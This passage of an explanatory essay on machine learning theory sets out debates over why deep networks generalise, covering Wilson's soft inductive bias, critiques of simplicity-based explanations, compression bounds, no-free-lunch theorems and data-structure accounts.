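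In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues more generally for a *soft* inductive bias, which rules out no function but favours simpler ones. An *inductive bias* is whatever leads a learner to prefer some functions to others, apart from how well they fit the data.

The main example is a polynomial whose weights are penalised much more heavily for higher powers of x. Take w₁x + w₂x², with a penalty of 100w₁² + 10,000w₂². If the only training example has the value 1 at x = 1, any two weights that add up to 1 fit it, and the penalty is lowest when w₁ is about 0.99 and w₂ about 0.01. Adding a second example, with the value 4 at x = 2, makes x² the only perfect fit, so the model switches to it. In Wilson's experiments, a 15th-order polynomial with this kind of penalty did at least as well as a second-order one and an unpenalised 15th-order one, on three problems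 of differing complexity and at every sample size. A 150th-order version could fit both structured data and pure noise.

Wilson also used a *Gaussian process*, a method based on a probability distribution over functions, to reproduce Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random labels. It fitted every CIFAR-10 training label, and its test error rose steadily with the share of altered labels, so this behaviour is not unique to neural networks.

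Wilson argues that theory has been able to explain this behaviour for decades. The VC dimension cannot explain it because that measure depends only on the size of the hypothesis class, whereas Occam and PAC-Bayes bounds also depend on which functions are likely. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any good measure of generalisation must distinguish natural labels from random ones. The penalties in these bounds do so, and Wilson concludes that deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation.

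### Is this Occam's razor?

Sterkenburg and colleagues find the same three steps in Belkin's explanation, Wilson's and several others:

1. Many functions fit the data perfectly, so training must have a bias that selects one of them.
2. Researchers interpret this bias as a preference for simplicity, such as small weights, smooth curves or short programs.
3. They assume that simpler functions generalise better.

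Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that training must have a bias, but they are wary of calling it a simplicity bias, because every bias narrows the options and almost any bias could be described as a preference for simplicity. Their main objection is to the final assumption. They know of no theorem that links an individual function's simplicity to generalisation in the way that the fundamental theorem links a class's VC dimension to generalisation.

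Classical theorists had good reason to call low-capacity classes "simple", because such classes can fit few patterns and the theorists proved that low capacity gives a guarantee. In the newer accounts, researchers start from a property such as small weights and call it simplicity, and Occam's razor then makes it seem that the property must help. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this hides a substantive assumption that functions with the property suit the task.

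They also point out that a function's simplicity depends on the language used to describe it. Suppose the mango buyer records softness as a number *s* and colour as a number *c*, and calls a mango good if *s* is above 0.5. On a chart of *s* against *c*, the boundary is a straight line. If someone replaces *s* with *t* = *s* + 0.1 sin(20*c*), the records contain the same information, but the old boundary becomes a wave on the new chart, and a boundary that used to be wavy becomes straight. No fact about mangoes makes one chart the correct one. The VC dimension is unaffected, because renaming the inputs doesn't change how many ways the class can label them.

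The choice of language is itself part of the inductive bias, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note, and it also matters in practice. When Li and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every digit in the same way, the intrinsic dimension of the task for a convolutional network rose almost fivefold. The images still contained the same information, but they no longer suited a network built on the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

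Wilson's reply relies on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. By the *invariance theorem*, switching between two general-purpose programming languages changes this length by at most the length of a compiler, a program that translates one language into the other. Wilson estimates that a compiler takes up kilobytes at most, which is negligible next to terabytes of data.

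The Occam bound, however, depends on the description's length relative to the number of examples, not their size in bytes. A 10-kilobyte compiler adds at most 80,000 bits to a description. With two billion independent examples, these bits alone give a penalty of about 0.4 percentage points, but with the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 they give 74 points. The choice of language can therefore determine whether a bound on a small dataset is vacuous.

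Compilers can also be much longer than Wilson assumes. Someone could design a language in which a very complicated function has a one-bit name, but the language's compiler would have to contain that function. The bounds for safety judges in the last section used a language of this kind, since the code already included a pretrained model. The invariance theorem makes the choice of language unimportant only when the languages are easy to translate into each other, and it doesn't explain why functions with short programs should predict well.

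### Are compression bounds the missing theorem?

The Occam bound seems to contradict the claim that no theorem links an individual function's simplicity to generalisation. Its penalty for a function depends on the length of that function's description, and it assumes only that the examples are drawn independently from one distribution. Wilson points out that the bound holds even if the hypothesis class contains every possible program. It can also be fairly tight. For example, Wilson cites a bound of 16.6% on the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights.

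Sterkenburg and colleagues answer that the bound holds for any prior but is tight only if the chosen prior gives short descriptions to functions that fit the data. A code could instead give the shortest descriptions to functions that look like white noise. The bound would still be valid, but almost certainly vacuous for a network that recognises photographs. The usual codes work because real data suit them. Lotfi and colleagues, whose compression bounds are among the tightest, explain this by the "tremendous amount of structure" in real datasets. Sterkenburg and colleagues think such an assumption needs an argument.

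Sterkenburg makes the related point that the proof requires fixing the code before seeing the sample, but does not require the code to have anything to do with simplicity. The textbook by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David presents the bound as a justification of Occam's razor, but then concludes that functions do not differ inherently in how well they generalise.

This answer is correct, but compression bounds explain more than it suggests. They don't need to assume that the data suit the code, because the length of the compressed network shows whether they do. If a network fits its training images and has a short description, it probably has a small generalisation gap, however complicated the world is. The bound doesn't explain why a function with a short description fits the labels, or why training finds it. Classical theory has a similar limit, since a small class guarantees a small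 gap but may contain no function that fits the data.

A small hypothesis class provides a generalisation guarantee before anyone sees the data. If a network can fit random labels, the guarantee is available only after training, and only if the trained function turns out to be compressible, which depends on the task.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem rules out

The *no-free-lunch theorem* may seem to show that no bias, including one towards simplicity, is better than any other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with breakfast. Each morning for three days, a learner predicts from the previous days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible learners. Every learner, however sensible or absurd, has the same record across the eight histories:

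| Wrong predictions | Number of histories |
|---|---|
| 0 of 3 | 1 |
| 1 of 3 | 3 |
| 2 of 3 | 3 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 |

Whatever a learner predicts on a given morning, it will be wrong in half of the histories that are still possible. Likewise, in binary classification, every learner has an expected error of 50% on inputs outside the training sample when we average evenly over all possible labellings.

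David Wolpert, who published the theorem in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. On this view, there is no formal reason to prefer *cross-validation*, which picks the method that does best on held-out data, to a procedure that picks the one that does worst. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) expresses a learner's performance as an inner product of two vectors, each with an entry for every possible true function. A learner does well when its bias matches the problems it faces.

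The weak point is the even average. It makes both labels equally likely for every unseen input, however many examples the learner has seen, which amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert argued that anyone who prefers an algorithm must show that the real distribution of problems favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert must first justify the even average, and has not done so.

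They defend a weaker result that doesn't need the average. For every learner that uses only data, there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. This rules out a preference for simplicity that works on every task, but not one that works on most tasks people care about. It also leaves classical theory intact, because classical methods take both data and a hypothesis class as input, and the theorems guarantee a result close to the best in whichever low-capacity class the user chooses.

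Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that the no free lunch theorem has little relevance in practice. In any fixed language, fewer than one in a thousand of all possible labellings can be compressed by more than ten bits, so a uniform average over labellings is almost entirely an average over ones without a pattern. Real datasets do have patterns, and Goldblum and colleagues argue that real problems share much of their structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it. They also cite work by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter showing that a preference for low complexity is sufficient for learning when the data have low complexity. That result explicitly assumes low-complexity data, but doesn't show that the data people care about meet this assumption.

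Every learner needs a suitable bias, but Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that in classical theory a learner needs a suitable class only to achieve a low error. The generalisation gap is guaranteed to be small whether or not the class suits the task. An interpolating network has no training error, so its generalisation gap equals its true error. If that gap were guaranteed to be small on every task, the network would predict well on every task, which the no-free-lunch theorem rules out. The newer explanations therefore require an assumption about the task even to explain a small gap.

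### Why would simple functions suit real tasks?

One possible answer is that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes, as a basic principle of reasoning, that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Chen accepts that nothing more fundamental can justify this principle, but argues that induction has to start from some such principle. Sterkenburg and colleagues find it hard to accept such a general claim about the world. They add that the success of machine learning may be evidence that the world is simple, but that success is what we are trying to explain. Simple laws of nature also don't guarantee simple classifiers, because the rule for telling cats from dogs in photographs is not a law of nature, and simple laws can produce very complicated images.

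Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they choose which categories to use, what to measure and which examples to keep. These choices may leave patterns that a learner can find, even if it receives only raw input such as the colour values of pixels. This explanation fits curated datasets such as CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are familiar things like cars and frogs. It is less convincing for language models, which learn from text that others wrote for their own purposes. Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that in such cases people contribute little beyond identifying the material as text.

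A more modest answer is that a network's bias suits particular kinds of data. Batterman and Woodward (2025) develop this answer for images in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*. They attribute the puzzle to statistical learning theory's lack of assumptions about data. Natural images, they argue, follow very specific distributions, with two features that deep networks are well suited to exploit. One is *power-law scaling*, where the statistics keep the same form at different levels of zoom. The other is correlation among many pixels at once, such as those along an edge, which can't be detected by comparing pixels two at a time. They argue that this structure comes from the world and that people contribute comparatively little to it.

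This explanation is easier to test than the claim that the world is simple, because researchers can measure a dataset's statistics. But it is less general than Occam's razor. Batterman and Woodward leave open whether the same scaling occurs in data other than images, and Sterkenburg and colleagues doubt that they would call it simplicity.

There is some evidence that the match varies between domains. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Damien Teney and others that found the bias of ReLU networks to be close to optimal for classifying images but poorly suited to other tasks, such as learning from tables. They also cite Ohad Shamir, who argued in 2022 that a method that can fit noise harmlessly on one problem can't do so on some others.

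Wilson emphasises contrary evidence. Transformers have replaced specialised architectures in many fields, and Goldblum and colleagues derived non-vacuous bounds for image networks applied to tabular data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier evidence. A bias only has to do better than guessing to give a non-vacuous bound, so it can give one on many kinds of data and still be a poor choice for some of them.
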